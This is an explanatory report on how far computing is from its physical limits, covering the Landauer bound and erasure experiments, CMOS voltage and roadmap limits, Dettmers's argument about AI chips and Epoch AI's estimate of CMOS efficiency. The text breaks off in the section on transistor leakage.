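# How far computing is from its physical and algorithmic limits, and how much efficiency AI can still gain

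## What computing efficiency means and which physical laws limit it

Computing efficiency is the amount of computation a machine does per unit of energy. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI uses a great deal of electricity. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the electricity consumption of the world's data centres at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and cites a projection that it will roughly double by 2030.

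Estimates of how much further efficiency can rise differ enormously. At the low end, engineers who assume that computers will keep using today's kind of transistor expect roughly another tenfold gain. At the high end, *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) calculates that AI systems use about 5 x 10^19 times the energy that thermodynamics requires.

Both figures may be correct, because they measure different things. A token is the word fragment, typically three or four characters of English, that a language model reads or produces in one step. Litowitz and colleagues take the electricity used per token to be 1.8 joules and compare it with the least heat a machine must release to erase 12 bits, their working figure for the information in a token. That minimum doesn't include any energy for the arithmetic operations, on the order of 10^12, that a model does to produce the token.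 If the 1.8 joules are divided among those operations, each uses about 6 x 10^8 times the minimum for erasing a single bit. So about eleven of the nearly twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) come from counting the bits in a token instead of the operations needed to produce it.

### Units of computation

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single multiplication or addition of two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. Precision is the number of bits used to store each number. Scientific simulations mostly use 64 bits (FP64), while AI systems use 16, 8 or even 4 (FP16, FP8, FP4). Fewer bits mean smaller circuits and fewer wires to charge, so each operation uses less energy but is less precise.

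The usual measure of hardware efficiency is FLOP per joule, or operations divided by energy. Sharma lists 5.9 x 10^10 FLOP per joule at FP64 for El Capitan, an American supercomputer. The figure is about 4 x 10^12 at FP16 for Nvidia's B200 AI chip and about 2.5 x 10^13 at FP4 for its 2026 successor, the R200. These figures overstate the AI chips' advantage, because El Capitan's is a sustained rate on a benchmark, whereas Nvidia's are peak rates that count multiplications by zero even though the chip skips them. Real AI workloads reach only part of the peak, a share called utilisation, which Litowitz and colleagues put at 45 to 55% for large clusters. Allowing for data movement, cooling and idle time, Sharma uses 10^12 FLOP per joule as a working figure for 2026.

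An AI model is a large set of numbers. Training adjusts them using example data, and inference applies the trained numbers to new requests. One training run may consume tens of gigawatt-hours over weeks or months, according to Litowitz and colleagues. A single request uses a fraction of a watt-hour, but requests arrive continuously.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a method needs to reach a given result, which FLOP per joule leaves out. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a fixed starting point. If a new training method reaches the old method's result with a tenth of the operations, then 10^24 FLOP with the new method count as 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

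### How a transistor circuit loses energy

Nearly all chips use CMOS, a technology that pairs two kinds of transistor, which are electrically controlled switches. In the simplest CMOS circuit, one switch connects an output wire to the supply voltage V and the other connects it to ground. The input signal closes one switch as it opens the other. The wire and the transistors it controls act as a small capacitor with capacitance C, which represents a 1 when charged and a 0 when discharged.

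To write a 1, the supply pushes a charge CV onto the wire at constant voltage V and so delivers an energy of CV². Only half of that ends up in the capacitor. The other half turns into heat in the resistance of the switch, and a better switch does not help, because the current is then larger and the total heat comes out the same. To write a 0 again, the second switch drains the wire to ground, and the stored half becomes heat as well. One full cycle therefore costs CV². (Idle transistors also leak some current, which adds to the bill.)

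The natural unit for such energies is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature. It is the typical energy of random thermal motion, about 4 x 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A wire with a capacitance of one femtofarad at 0.7 volts stores about 2.5 x 10^-16 joules, or about 60,000 kT.

Designers can reduce the loss by lowering C or V. They can also raise the supply voltage gradually, which keeps the voltage across the switch small, and later draw the charge back out. This technique, called adiabatic switching, is the basis of most proposals for reversible computing, in which each step can be undone.

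### The Landauer bound

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that resetting a bit must release heat, whatever the machine is made of. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a simple version of the argument, in which a bit is a particle in one of two wells, the left for 0 and the right for 1. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the bit's entropy is k ln 2 if both wells are equally likely. A reset puts the particle in the left well wherever it started, which leaves only one possible state and reduces the entropy to zero.

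The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T they gain that much entropy by absorbing heat:

Q ≥ kT ln 2

The minimum energy needed to erase one bit at 300 kelvin is 1.38 x 10^-23 x 300 x 0.693, or about 2.9 x 10^-21 joules. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 x 10^20 bits.

A logical operation must release heat when it merges two possible earlier states into one. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) reports that John von Neumann was wrong to speculate in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy. Turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0 merges no states, so it has no minimum heat. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, does merge states, because three of its four input pairs give the same output. *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy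 Computing* (DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, 2016) calculates that if all four input pairs are equally likely and the inputs are not kept, the gate loses 0.82 k of entropy per use and must release at least 0.82 kT of heat.

The minimum can be far smaller when some inputs are much more likely than others. DeBenedictis and colleagues also analyse a memory cell that is given a value to store in 1% of steps and already holds that value in 99% of those cases. It loses about 0.0006 k of entropy per step. The actual bound is therefore kT ln 2 per lost bit, and the shorthand "kT ln 2 per operation" holds only under particular assumptions.

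*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) applies the bound to closed cycles, in which the memory returns to its starting condition. The paper describes a machine that can seem to avoid the bound by copying data into a register full of zeros. The copying is reversible and can release arbitrarily little heat. But someone had to set the register to zero, and a machine that reuses its memory has to do so itself repeatedly.

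Sharma lists the bound of 3.5 x 10^20 erasures per joule in the same table as the efficiencies of present machines, but warns that erasures and FLOP are not strictly comparable units. A floating-point operation involves many bit operations, and how many of those must erase something depends on the circuit. The difference of eight or nine orders of magnitude between the bound and 10^12 FLOP per joule is therefore not a direct measure of how much efficiency can still improve.

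### Laboratory tests

For fifty years the bound had only theoretical support, and some physicists and philosophers doubted it. The first test appeared in 2012, and Bérut and colleagues give the full account. They trapped a glass bead two micrometres wide in water with a laser that switched between two spots 10,000 times a second, creating two wells. To erase, they lowered the barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT, pushed the bead towards the chosen well with a flow of water, and raised the barrier again. Slower pushes released less heat. The heat extrapolated to 0.72 kT for infinitely slow erasure, compared with a predicted 0.693 kT. However, the bead sometimes ended up in the wrong well, and the figure averages only the successful runs. This is a weakness, because the minimum heat is lower when erasure is incomplete.

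Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, tracked a small bead with a camera while a computer adjusted the voltages around it every 10 milliseconds to imitate two wells with a barrier of 13 kT between them. Complete erasure required 0.71 ± 0.03 kT in the slow limit. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the wells, so the bead had two possible states both before and after. This required 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control may be the more telling result, because it links the energy required to merging states, not to handling the bead. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an electrical counterpart in which charge crossed a resistor without any loss of known information, and the heat was much less than kT ln 2.

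Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, tested Landauer's bound using magnets less than 100 nanometres across, similar to the bits on a hard disk. Erasing a bit dissipated 1.45 ± 0.35 kT in one set of runs and 1.0 ± 0.22 kT in another. Both values are above the bound, the first by a factor of two, and Hong and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to magnets that were misaligned by about a degree. The experiment shows that a practical kind of memory can come within a small factor of the bound, but it doesn't test the bound's exact value precisely.

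*Information and thermodynamics* (Dago, Pereda and colleagues, 2021) reports a precise test of Landauer's bound, which is about 0.693 kT per erased bit. The bit was a tiny vibrating silicon beam with two energy wells created electrically. Erasing it required 0.695 ± 0.012 kT of energy in the slow limit, and only 10% more than the bound when the erasure took about 100 milliseconds.

A hundred milliseconds is still a long time for a processor that takes billions of steps a second. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) studied how the work needed for erasure depends on its duration, using a beam that vibrates about 1,090 times a second. For slow erasures, the excess over kT ln 2 (about 0.69 kT) is inversely proportional to the duration. By their fit, an erasure lasting 20 vibrations needs about 0.2 kT extra. If it lasts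 less than about two vibrations, heat cannot leave the beam in time, the memory warms up, and even an ideal procedure needs about kT instead of 0.69 kT. These limits depend on how quickly the device settles, so a smaller and quicker device could stay near the bound at higher speeds.

The temperature in the Landauer bound has to be the one at which the memory actually fluctuates, so cooling or warming the memory's random motion shifts the bound. This explains how erasure in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) could take only 0.53 kT of energy, 78% of the usual bound, without violating it. The experimenters had added a delay to the feedback that creates the memory's potential wells, and the delay cooled the memory's random motion. With the opposite setting, the memory warmed up and the energy required rose to 120% of the usual bound.

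These measurements cover only the work done on the bead, magnet or beam, and exclude the lasers, cameras and electromagnets around it, which use far more energy. The tests confirm that the bound is correct and that a single bit can approach it, but they don't show that a whole computer can.

### Why reliable signals need tens of kT

A bit held by an energy of only 0.7 kT would be useless, because thermal motion would flip it constantly. The usual rule, as Frank (2017), in *Fundamental Energy Limits and Reversible Computing Revisited*, states it, is that an error rate of one in R needs a signal energy, or an energy barrier between 0 and 1, of at least

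E = kT ln R

The rule follows from the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a thermal fluctuation of energy E falls as e^(-E/kT). A chip with 10^11 transistors that each switch 10^9 times a second has about 3 x 10^27 switching events a year. Keeping errors to one a year requires about 63 kT per signal, or about 90 times the Landauer bound. The required energy depends logarithmically on the error rate, so making errors a thousand times rarer would add only another 7 kT.

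Frank calls the rule informal conventional wisdom that nobody has proved in general, and he has explored circuits whose signals fluctuate chaotically and carry the answer in their long-run average. For ordinary logic, the rule is still a good guide to what designers do. Frank noted that the industry's roadmap showed the energy of the smallest transistor gate levelling off at about 2 electronvolts, or 80 kT. Practical circuits need much more because their gates are often about 20 times the minimum width, each output feeds several gates, and the wires between them add capacitance. Frank put the resulting energy of a circuit node at about 40,000 kT, so the practical limit for a circuit is hundreds of times higher than the thermal limit of tens of kT for the smallest device.

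A machine needs 63 kT in the signal, much as a ball needs a high wall between two hollows to stay in one of them, but it does not have to turn that energy into heat. In one of the erasure experiments, Jun and colleagues lowered and raised a barrier of 13 kT and lost only 0.71 kT. CMOS circuits lose all the signal energy because they drain it to ground each time, but in principle a circuit could recover most of it.

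### Limits on speed and storage

Quantum mechanics limits how fast a machine can compute with a given amount of energy. Two quantum states are distinct if a measurement can always tell them apart, and a computing step has to lead from one distinct state to another. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes a time of at least

t = h/4E

where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level.

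The proof is short. A quantum state is a mixture of energy levels, and each level's contribution rotates like a clock hand at a speed proportional to its energy. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is the weighted average of these hands. The two states are distinct when this average is zero, and Margolus and Levitin use a simple inequality for the cosine to show that reaching zero takes at least h/4E. This implies a maximum rate of 4E/h, but for a long sequence of distinct states the maximum is half that, 2E/h. Adding one joule to a computer can therefore add at most about 3 x 10^33 operations per second.

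The energy in this formula is the energy the machine contains. Frank points out that the machine need not dissipate this energy, so the bound does not limit operations per joule consumed. The bound is also far above current speeds, since one electronvolt permits about 10^15 changes a second and processors run at a few times 10^9 cycles a second.

Physics also limits storage. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed in 1981 that the entropy of a system with energy E inside a sphere of radius R is at most 2πkER/ħc, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. Dividing by k ln 2 converts this to bits. A one-litre sphere containing a kilogram of matter could hold at most about 10^42 bits, counting all the energy in the matter's mass.

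Lloyd applied such limits to a hypothetical computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², it contains 9 x 10^16 joules. If all of that energy drove logic at the maximum rate of 4E/h, the computer would perform 5.4 x 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors would not change this total, because each would run proportionally slower. To estimate storage, Lloyd counted the states that the energy could occupy at thermal equilibrium in that volume, which gives about 10^31 bits, far below Bekenstein's limit.

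These numbers are of little use to engineers. In a real computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of its particles, and freeing it would mean turning the machine into something like a billion-degree fireball while keeping complete control of its state. Real computers also use enormous numbers of electrons for each bit, and Lloyd concedes that this redundancy makes them reliable and possible to manufacture. The figure is open to dispute even as a theoretical maximum. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits tighter by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial. For a less exotic machine that stores its bits in atomic nuclei, the same paper gives a serial limit of about 10^39 operations per second. Lloyd's limit applies to speed for a given mass, not heat for a given task, so none of this affects electricity costs.

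### Four meanings of "optimum"

A statement that computers are some number of times below their optimum can refer to any of four things.

| Optimum | What designers may change | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best conventional chip | Voltage, layout, materials and precision of CMOS circuits that discard their signal energy | Capacitance of gates and wires; the thermal margin for reliability |
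| Best irreversible machine | Any technology, as long as it erases bits along the way | kT ln 2 for each bit lost |
| Best physical machine | Any technology, including circuits that never erase | No known minimum heat per step; limits on speed and storage |
| Best algorithm | The method, on whatever machine | The fewest operations that give the result |

The factor of ten at the low end of the published range refers to the best conventional chip. DeBenedictis and colleagues were referring to the irreversible limit when they wrote in 2016 that computers ran at 100 to 10,000 times the minimum of about kT per operation. Litowitz and colleagues put the energy of a CMOS gate at 10^3 to 10^6 times the Landauer bound for each switching event. Their figure of 5 x 10^19 per token assumes both a machine that uses only kT ln 2 of energy for each bit it erases and a method that erases only 12 bits to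 produce a token. Physical laws set the minimum energy for erasing a bit but not the number of bits a language model must erase to write a sentence, and no one has shown that a 12-bit method exists.

Gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. If a model needs a tenth as many operations and runs on a chip that performs ten times as many operations per joule, it uses a hundredth of the energy.

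## The view that conventional chips are almost at their limit

The lowest estimates of the remaining improvement come from engineers who study transistors. They argue that the energy a transistor uses to switch cannot fall much further because its voltage cannot be lowered much more. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers reached a similar conclusion about AI chips through a different argument, and inferred that AI progress would soon stall as well.

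### Why a transistor needs a certain voltage

In a CMOS chip's transistors, current flows through a thin strip of silicon called the channel. A nearby electrode, the gate, turns the current on and off. When the transistor is off, an energy barrier in the channel stops most electrons. A voltage on the gate lowers the barrier and lets them through.

A few electrons cross even when the transistor is off, because thermal motion gives some of them unusually high energy. By the Boltzmann distribution, the share that can clear a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(-E/kT). A gate voltage V lowers the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron, so the current grows at best as

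I ∝ e^(qV/kT)

A tenfold change in current therefore requires a voltage change of at least (kT/q) ln 10. At room temperature this is 25.9 millivolts times 2.303, or about 60 millivolts, and at the 75 °C of a busy processor it is about 69 millivolts. Making the transistor smaller doesn't lower this minimum, because it depends only on temperature.

Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, turn this into a minimum energy. Suppose the transistor must carry r times as much current when it is on as when it is off. The gate voltage then has to swing by at least

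V ≥ (kT/q) ln r

An electron that moves through a voltage V takes up an energy qV, so the minimum is

E ≥ kT ln r per electron in the channel

For a current ratio r of a million, the formula gives a minimum of 0.36 volts, or 13.8 kT per electron. It resembles the reliability rule kT ln R, but r is a ratio of currents, not errors, and the total energy depends on the number of electrons in the channel. Real transistors need more than this minimum because their current rises more slowly than exponentially once they are mostly on.

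Designers could accept a smaller ratio, but every 60 millivolts they give up multiplies the leakage of each idle transistor by ten. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* puts the operating voltage of current transistors at about 1 volt and calls for new types that work well at less than 0.3 volts. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so that reduction would cut it by a factor of about 11. The 60-millivolt limit applies only to switches in which electrons pass over a barrier, as they do in today's transistors, so it does not limit computing in general.

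### How much improvement is left

The semiconductor industry publishes its expectations in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which engineers from companies such as TSMC, Samsung and IBM help write. IEEE's *More Moore* (2020), the roadmap's chapter on logic and memory, set a target of at least 30% less energy per switching event, at a given performance, for each new generation of manufacturing technology. But it forecast a reduction of only about 11% per generation from 2020 to 2034, because capacitance and voltage were both falling too slowly. Five reductions of 11% would leave 56% of the original energy per switching event, a 1.8-fold improvement over fourteen years.

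Frank and Edwards used the 2022 edition of the roadmap, which runs to 2037, and found about a twofold improvement left. They think perhaps another factor of four is possible after the roadmap ends, before thermal noise disturbs the channel, for a total of about eight. According to Frank (2022), in *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing*, switching one of the thin silicon sheets that form a transistor's channel would involve only about 14 electrons by 2037. The gate energy per channel would be about 80 kT, the same as in the roadmap he cited in 2017 and not far above the 63 kT needed for reliable signals.

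Frank and Edwards's final range is 2 to 12 times, depending on how far the voltage can fall. The upper end assumes that the 2037 transistors run at 0.245 volts, which would save a further factor of six. At that voltage a channel holds only about 27 kT, and they acknowledge that the calculation assumes noise is not yet a problem. Their model allows larger savings for slow chips at even lower voltages (up to 24.6 times more throughput for the same small power budget), but they discount these because the channel energies would be far inside the noisy range. The thermal limit for conventional chips is therefore a matter of judgement, within a factor of several.

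To estimate the signal energy in a working circuit, Frank and Edwards multiply the energy of one channel by the number of sheets in each transistor (one to four), by the two transistors in the simplest gate, and by a factor of 30 to 40 for wiring and the rest of the circuit. The result is 60 to 320 times the energy of one channel. They expect the typical signal energy in a circuit to reach its minimum around 2030, at about 0.2 femtojoules, or about 48,000 kT, which is close to Frank's 2017 figure.

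No physical law fixes the overhead at 30 to 40, so the physical argument is weaker here than for the channel, which has a thermodynamic minimum. Shorter wires or a different layout could reduce the overhead, and the estimate of 2 to 12 times doesn't include such changes.

In *Industry perspective*, an article in *APL Electronic Devices*, Frank and Edwards (2025) repeat the forecast of a twofold gain, now over the next dozen years. They conclude that miniaturisation alone cannot get around the voltage limit, and recommend adiabatic circuits instead. Frank has a commercial interest in that conclusion. He gave the earlier talks as a researcher at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, but Power Electronics World's *Reversible computing and near zero-energy silicon chips* introduces him as senior scientist at Vaire Computing, which is developing such circuits.

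However, the twofold figure comes from the roadmap, so it does not depend on his word, and he was already presenting it at Sandia. In *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology*, two Japanese device physicists, Hiramoto and Wakabayashi, plot the roadmap's 2024 edition and also find that gains in speed and energy have slowed, mainly because of fundamental physical limits and growing parasitic effects. They work on a national programme to develop the next conventional transistors, so unlike him they have an interest in conventional chips continuing to improve. A year earlier, in *Future Perspectives of CMOS Logic Innovation Beyond 2nm* (2024), they wrote more mildly that progress may slow but that advances in CMOS "will not stop soon".

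The roadmap may be somewhat too pessimistic. The journalist Dave Lammers reported that TSMC's 2-nanometre process uses 30% less power than its predecessor at the same speed. The roadmap's forecasters had expected the industry to miss that 30% target. If four more generations, three years apart, each achieved the same reduction, the efficiency gain by 2037 would be about 4.2 times instead of 2.

But shrinking is nearly over. According to Tom's Hardware, the Belgian research centre imec expects the spacing between transistor gates to stop falling in 2030, after which manufacturers will have to stack transistors on top of one another. TechInsights' *IBM’s NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* describes an early version, an IBM design that packs transistors twice as densely as the company's 2021 device and improves energy efficiency by 70%. TechInsights thinks the design extends the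 roadmap to somewhere between 2040 and 2050. Even so, a 70% gain in efficiency is within the twofold estimate.

### Why extra transistors may have to stay idle

Engineers could once shrink transistors and run them faster without increasing a chip's heat per unit area, a pattern called Dennard scaling. Reducing a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor s cut its capacitance by s and its switching energy, CV², by s³. The same area could then hold s² times as many transistors, each switching s times as fast, so power per unit area stayed constant. TechSpot's *Rising power density and heat threaten the future of advanced semiconductors* dates the end of Dennard scaling to the mid-2000s, when further voltage reductions became impractical.

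If transistors shrink by a factor of s in length and width but the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switching event falls only by a factor of s. The same area holds s² times as many transistors, so power density rises by a factor of s even if the clock speed does not change. The chip then has to run hotter, run more slowly or leave some of its area, known as dark silicon, switched off.

Frank and Edwards apply this to the roadmap. By 2037 a given area could do up to 14.6 times as much computing, but each switching event would use only about half as much energy, so power density would rise roughly 7.2 times. They round this up to eight, at which a 700-watt graphics chip would give off 5,600 watts. (The unrounded ratio gives about 5,000.) If power density has to stay constant, a processor running at 3.18 gigahertz must slow to 440 megahertz, and throughput rises only 2.03 times, the same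 as efficiency.

IEEE's 2020 forecast shows a similar but less severe pattern. It projects that average clock speed at constant power density will fall to 0.8 gigahertz in 2034, and that throughput will grow by a factor of 3.8, whereas better cooling might allow a factor of 14. Wires add to the problem because their resistance rises steeply as they get thinner.

Better cooling can relax this limit. Frank and Edwards mention the Cerebras WSE-2, a single AI chip the size of a dinner plate that uses up to 23 kilowatts and has its own pumps. Cooling allows more computing in a given space but does not reduce the electricity needed for each operation. Designers can also make use of dark silicon by filling it with specialised circuits that run one at a time and do their particular job with less energy.

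### Dettmers's argument about AI chips

Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, best known for methods that let language models run at low precision. In December 2025 he published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever people can.) He later said that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the text, mostly from his own dictation. On hardware, he argues that moving data now uses more resources than computing, that graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) stopped getting better value around 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once. His argument doesn't use the transistor voltage limit.

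Dettmers's strongest argument is about data movement. A processor has to bring numbers from distant memory to the circuits that combine them, and smaller transistors make the arithmetic more efficient but don't shorten the distance much. Dettmers points out that a processor's larger caches (small on-chip memories) use the same technology as its smallest but are slower because they are further away. He says a manufacturer could easily put 10 exaflops (10^19 operations per second) on a chip, but memory could not keep it supplied with data.

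Measurements support him on energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) cites a 2004 study in which wires accounted for about half of a processor's switching power, and says their share has probably grown since. An FP16 operation typically takes 0.15 picojoules, while fetching data from a separate memory chip takes 5 picojoules per bit. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as more than 500 operations. Memory is also falling further behind computation in speed. According to figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the computing performance of AI chips doubles about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth only every 4.1. At those rates, computing performance grows about twentyfold in ten years and memory bandwidth about fivefold.

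He overstates the case when he writes that the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay in a plain wire, because resistance and capacitance both grow with length and the delay depends on their product. Designers avoid most of that delay by inserting amplifiers along the wire. The energy is the capacitance times the square of the voltage (CV²), so it grows only in proportion to length. A chip can also use each number for many calculations after fetching it, which spreads the energy of the fetch across them. The ratio of 500 to 1 therefore applies when a number is used once, and it is lower for a well-organised workload.

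Dettmers's claim that "GPUs maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" is wrong as worded. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year, which, if growth was steady, means it rose about sixteenfold between 2018 and 2025. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, making it about 37 times more cost-effective. Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, multiplying each operation by the number of bits in its numbers, so splitting 16-bit operations into twice as many 8-bit ones doesn't raise a chip's measured performance.

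His claim may make more sense if he means that only special features have improved since 2018. The features he lists are 16-bit precision, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction), high-bandwidth memory, hardware for copying blocks of data, and finally 8-bit and 4-bit precision. Nvidia's own account is consistent with much of this. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk by its chief scientist, William Dally, divides a thousandfold gain in ten years into about 16 times from number formats, 12.5 times from more complex instructions and only 2.5 times from better manufacturing. The remaining factor of two comes from sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero), which helps only when a model has the right pattern of zeros.

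These gains have limits. Complex instructions save energy because the chip fetches and decodes one command for many operations, and once that overhead is small there is little left to save. Number formats have gone from 32 bits to 4, and only two more halvings would reach a single bit. Dettmers says that his research had already identified the best low-precision formats and that further changes will trade memory against computing speed. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting the language model DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to NVFP4, the company's 4-bit format, changed its scores on three tests by only one or two points. A rival 4-bit format needed 36% more training text to match NVFP4. Better formats can therefore still help without changing the number of bits, but gains of that size are small compared with the earlier factor of 16.

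Dettmers hasn't shown that no new features will follow. In a June 2026 lecture, Dally put the total gain at 5,000 times over 12 years and added a cause to his list, which was joining several chips in one package (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026). Two chips side by side also use about twice the power, so this addition is less impressive than it sounds. But his list had grown, and "one-off" describes almost any engineering improvement after it has happened. A series of such improvements can last a long time, and the only way to predict when it will end is to examine the remaining candidates. Dettmers names three (faster memory, better packaging and the design of whole racks of chips) and expects the rack improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027, but he gives no calculation for any of them.

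### From chips to AI capability

Device physicists have shown only that the energy of a switching event in conventional logic can probably fall by a factor of 2 to 12. The energy used to produce an AI answer also depends on how many switching events each operation needs, how far the data travel and how many operations the model performs. The limit of 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current doesn't apply to any of these.

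Past efficiency gains suggest that this view leaves out a lot, because only part of them came from lower gate energy. Frank and Edwards compare ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, with Frontier, the fastest of 2022. Frontier performed about 41,600 times as many operations per joule. Lower gate energy accounts for a factor of about 200, and everything else in the design accounts for a factor of about 208. In Dally's account of Nvidia's chips, manufacturing contributed even less.

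Dettmers bases his forecast for AI on scaling laws, the finding that each equal improvement in a model's performance requires multiplying the computation used. He argues that improving GPUs used to offset this growth, so that costs rose only linearly, and that without further GPU improvements costs will rise exponentially. He therefore concluded in December 2025 that one or perhaps two years of scaling remained.

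But if performance per dollar still grows by 49% a year, the offset has not disappeared, though it was also never large enough to do what Dettmers describes. At that rate, a fixed budget takes almost six years to buy ten times as much computing, and faster growth has to come from higher spending. How long scaling can last then depends mostly on how much money and electricity companies can obtain, and he estimates neither. Companies may also be able to get more out of the hardware they already have. Dan Fu of Together AI replied that training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's peak performance.

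His examples also weaken the link between chips and capability. He writes that Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two small Chinese companies, reached the level of the leading models without many resources, and warns that better research could make the large companies' hardware a liability. If so, AI can improve even if GPUs don't. He answers that the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, is "close to physically optimal". He supports this with a general description of what the design does, not with a lower bound or a measurement. It is a judgement about algorithms, which can't be tested by studying the physics of chips.

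The conclusion in his title also depends on a claim about robots. Dettmers counts physical work as part of AGI, and argues that robots will have little impact because data about the physical world cost too much to collect and factories already have specialised machines. That argument would be equally strong or weak if transistors could still improve a thousandfold.

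## The view that today's chip technology can still improve about 200-fold

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a 2023 paper by Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, estimates how far the energy of a whole arithmetic operation can fall, counting every transistor that switches and every wire that carries a signal. Transistor engineers make this estimate for a single switching event. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that CMOS chips could reach about 4.7 x 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. By their conversion, that is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip.

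They wanted an upper limit that was accurate to within a factor of ten, and they gave a range for each input, so anyone can check the steps. The limit applies to digital chips that represent data as electric charge, keep memory apart from logic and turn the signal energy into heat at every switch. The energy per operation has two parts:

E = (Q x N) + (C x L x N x V²)

Q is the energy needed to switch one transistor, and N is the number of switches per operation. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of wire attached to each switch, and V is the supply voltage.

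### Energy for switching transistors

To estimate Q, Ho and colleagues start from the Landauer bound and add one or two orders of magnitude for reliability. Earlier studies estimated 3 x 10^-20 to 6 x 10^-19 joules per switch, and Ho and colleagues extend the upper end to 10^-18. The resulting range is about 7 to 240 kT. The low end is too low for ordinary logic, because a 7 kT signal fails about once in a thousand switches under the reliability rule kT ln R. On a logarithmic scale, about three fifths of the range lies below the 63 kT that a large chip needs to make only one error a year, although the charge on the attached wire adds some margin.

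For N, they count the transistors in a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. It has 16 AND gates, one for each pair of bits, and 12 small adders that sum the results, for a total of 368 transistors. They reduce this to 300 because a circuit designed as a whole needs fewer. In a typical chip, only about 10% of transistors switch in each clock cycle, so the minimum is about 30 switches per operation.

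The maximum of 3,000 allows ten times as many transistors, to cover control circuits and other overhead, and assumes that they all switch. The H100 suggests that this overhead is realistic. It has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each FP16 operation it completes per clock cycle. If a third of those serve FP16 arithmetic, the chip uses about 49,000 transistors per operation, roughly ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

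Multiplying the two ranges gives between 9 x 10^-19 and 3 x 10^-15 joules per operation. If only transistors used energy, a chip could therefore do between 3.3 x 10^14 and 1.1 x 10^18 operations per joule.

### Energy for charging wires

The wire term has four inputs, and three of them assume large improvements on present chips.

Wire capacitance is about 2 x 10^-10 farads per metre today. It barely changed between 2007 and 2022, and the industry roadmap projects no reduction over the following 15 years. By the paper's own reasoning, better insulation between the wires could reduce it at most fourfold, yet the paper's range extends to a tenfold reduction.

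Ho and colleagues estimate the present wire length by assuming that all of the H100's 700 watts goes into charging wires, that the supply is 1 volt, and that a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle. This gives about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, or five times the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates. They then assume that this ratio will hold as transistors shrink. The roadmap's gate spacing of 38 nanometres in 2037 gives an upper value of 190 nanometres of wire per transistor, and a spacing of 2.5 nanometres, based on silicon's crystal lattice, gives a lower value of 12.5.

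The supply voltage ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, which changes the wire energy by a factor of 36. A transistor can in theory switch at 0.036 volts, but its current when on would be only about four times its current when off, and the paper rejects this as impractical. The fourth input, the number of wires, is again 30 to 3,000, because the paper assumes that each switch charges one wire.

The paper gives the limit as 1.5 x 10^13 to 1.3 x 10^18 operations per joule, but its inputs multiply to between 2.4 x 10^13 and 1.3 x 10^19. The error probably doesn't affect the final estimate, because the simulation draws from the inputs, not the printed range. But the most favourable combination of inputs is physically impossible. A wire 12.5 nanometres long with the lowest capacitance would hold a sixth of an electron's charge at 0.1 volts. Charging it would take 2.5 x 10^-21 joules, slightly less than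 the Landauer bound for erasing one bit.

### Why leakage drops out

Ho and colleagues check whether leakage could set the limit, because idle transistors can waste a lot of power. Some studies report leakage of about 10 nanoamperes per transistor in older designs. At that rate, 80 billion idle transistors at 0.65 volts would waste 520 watts, most of an H100's power.

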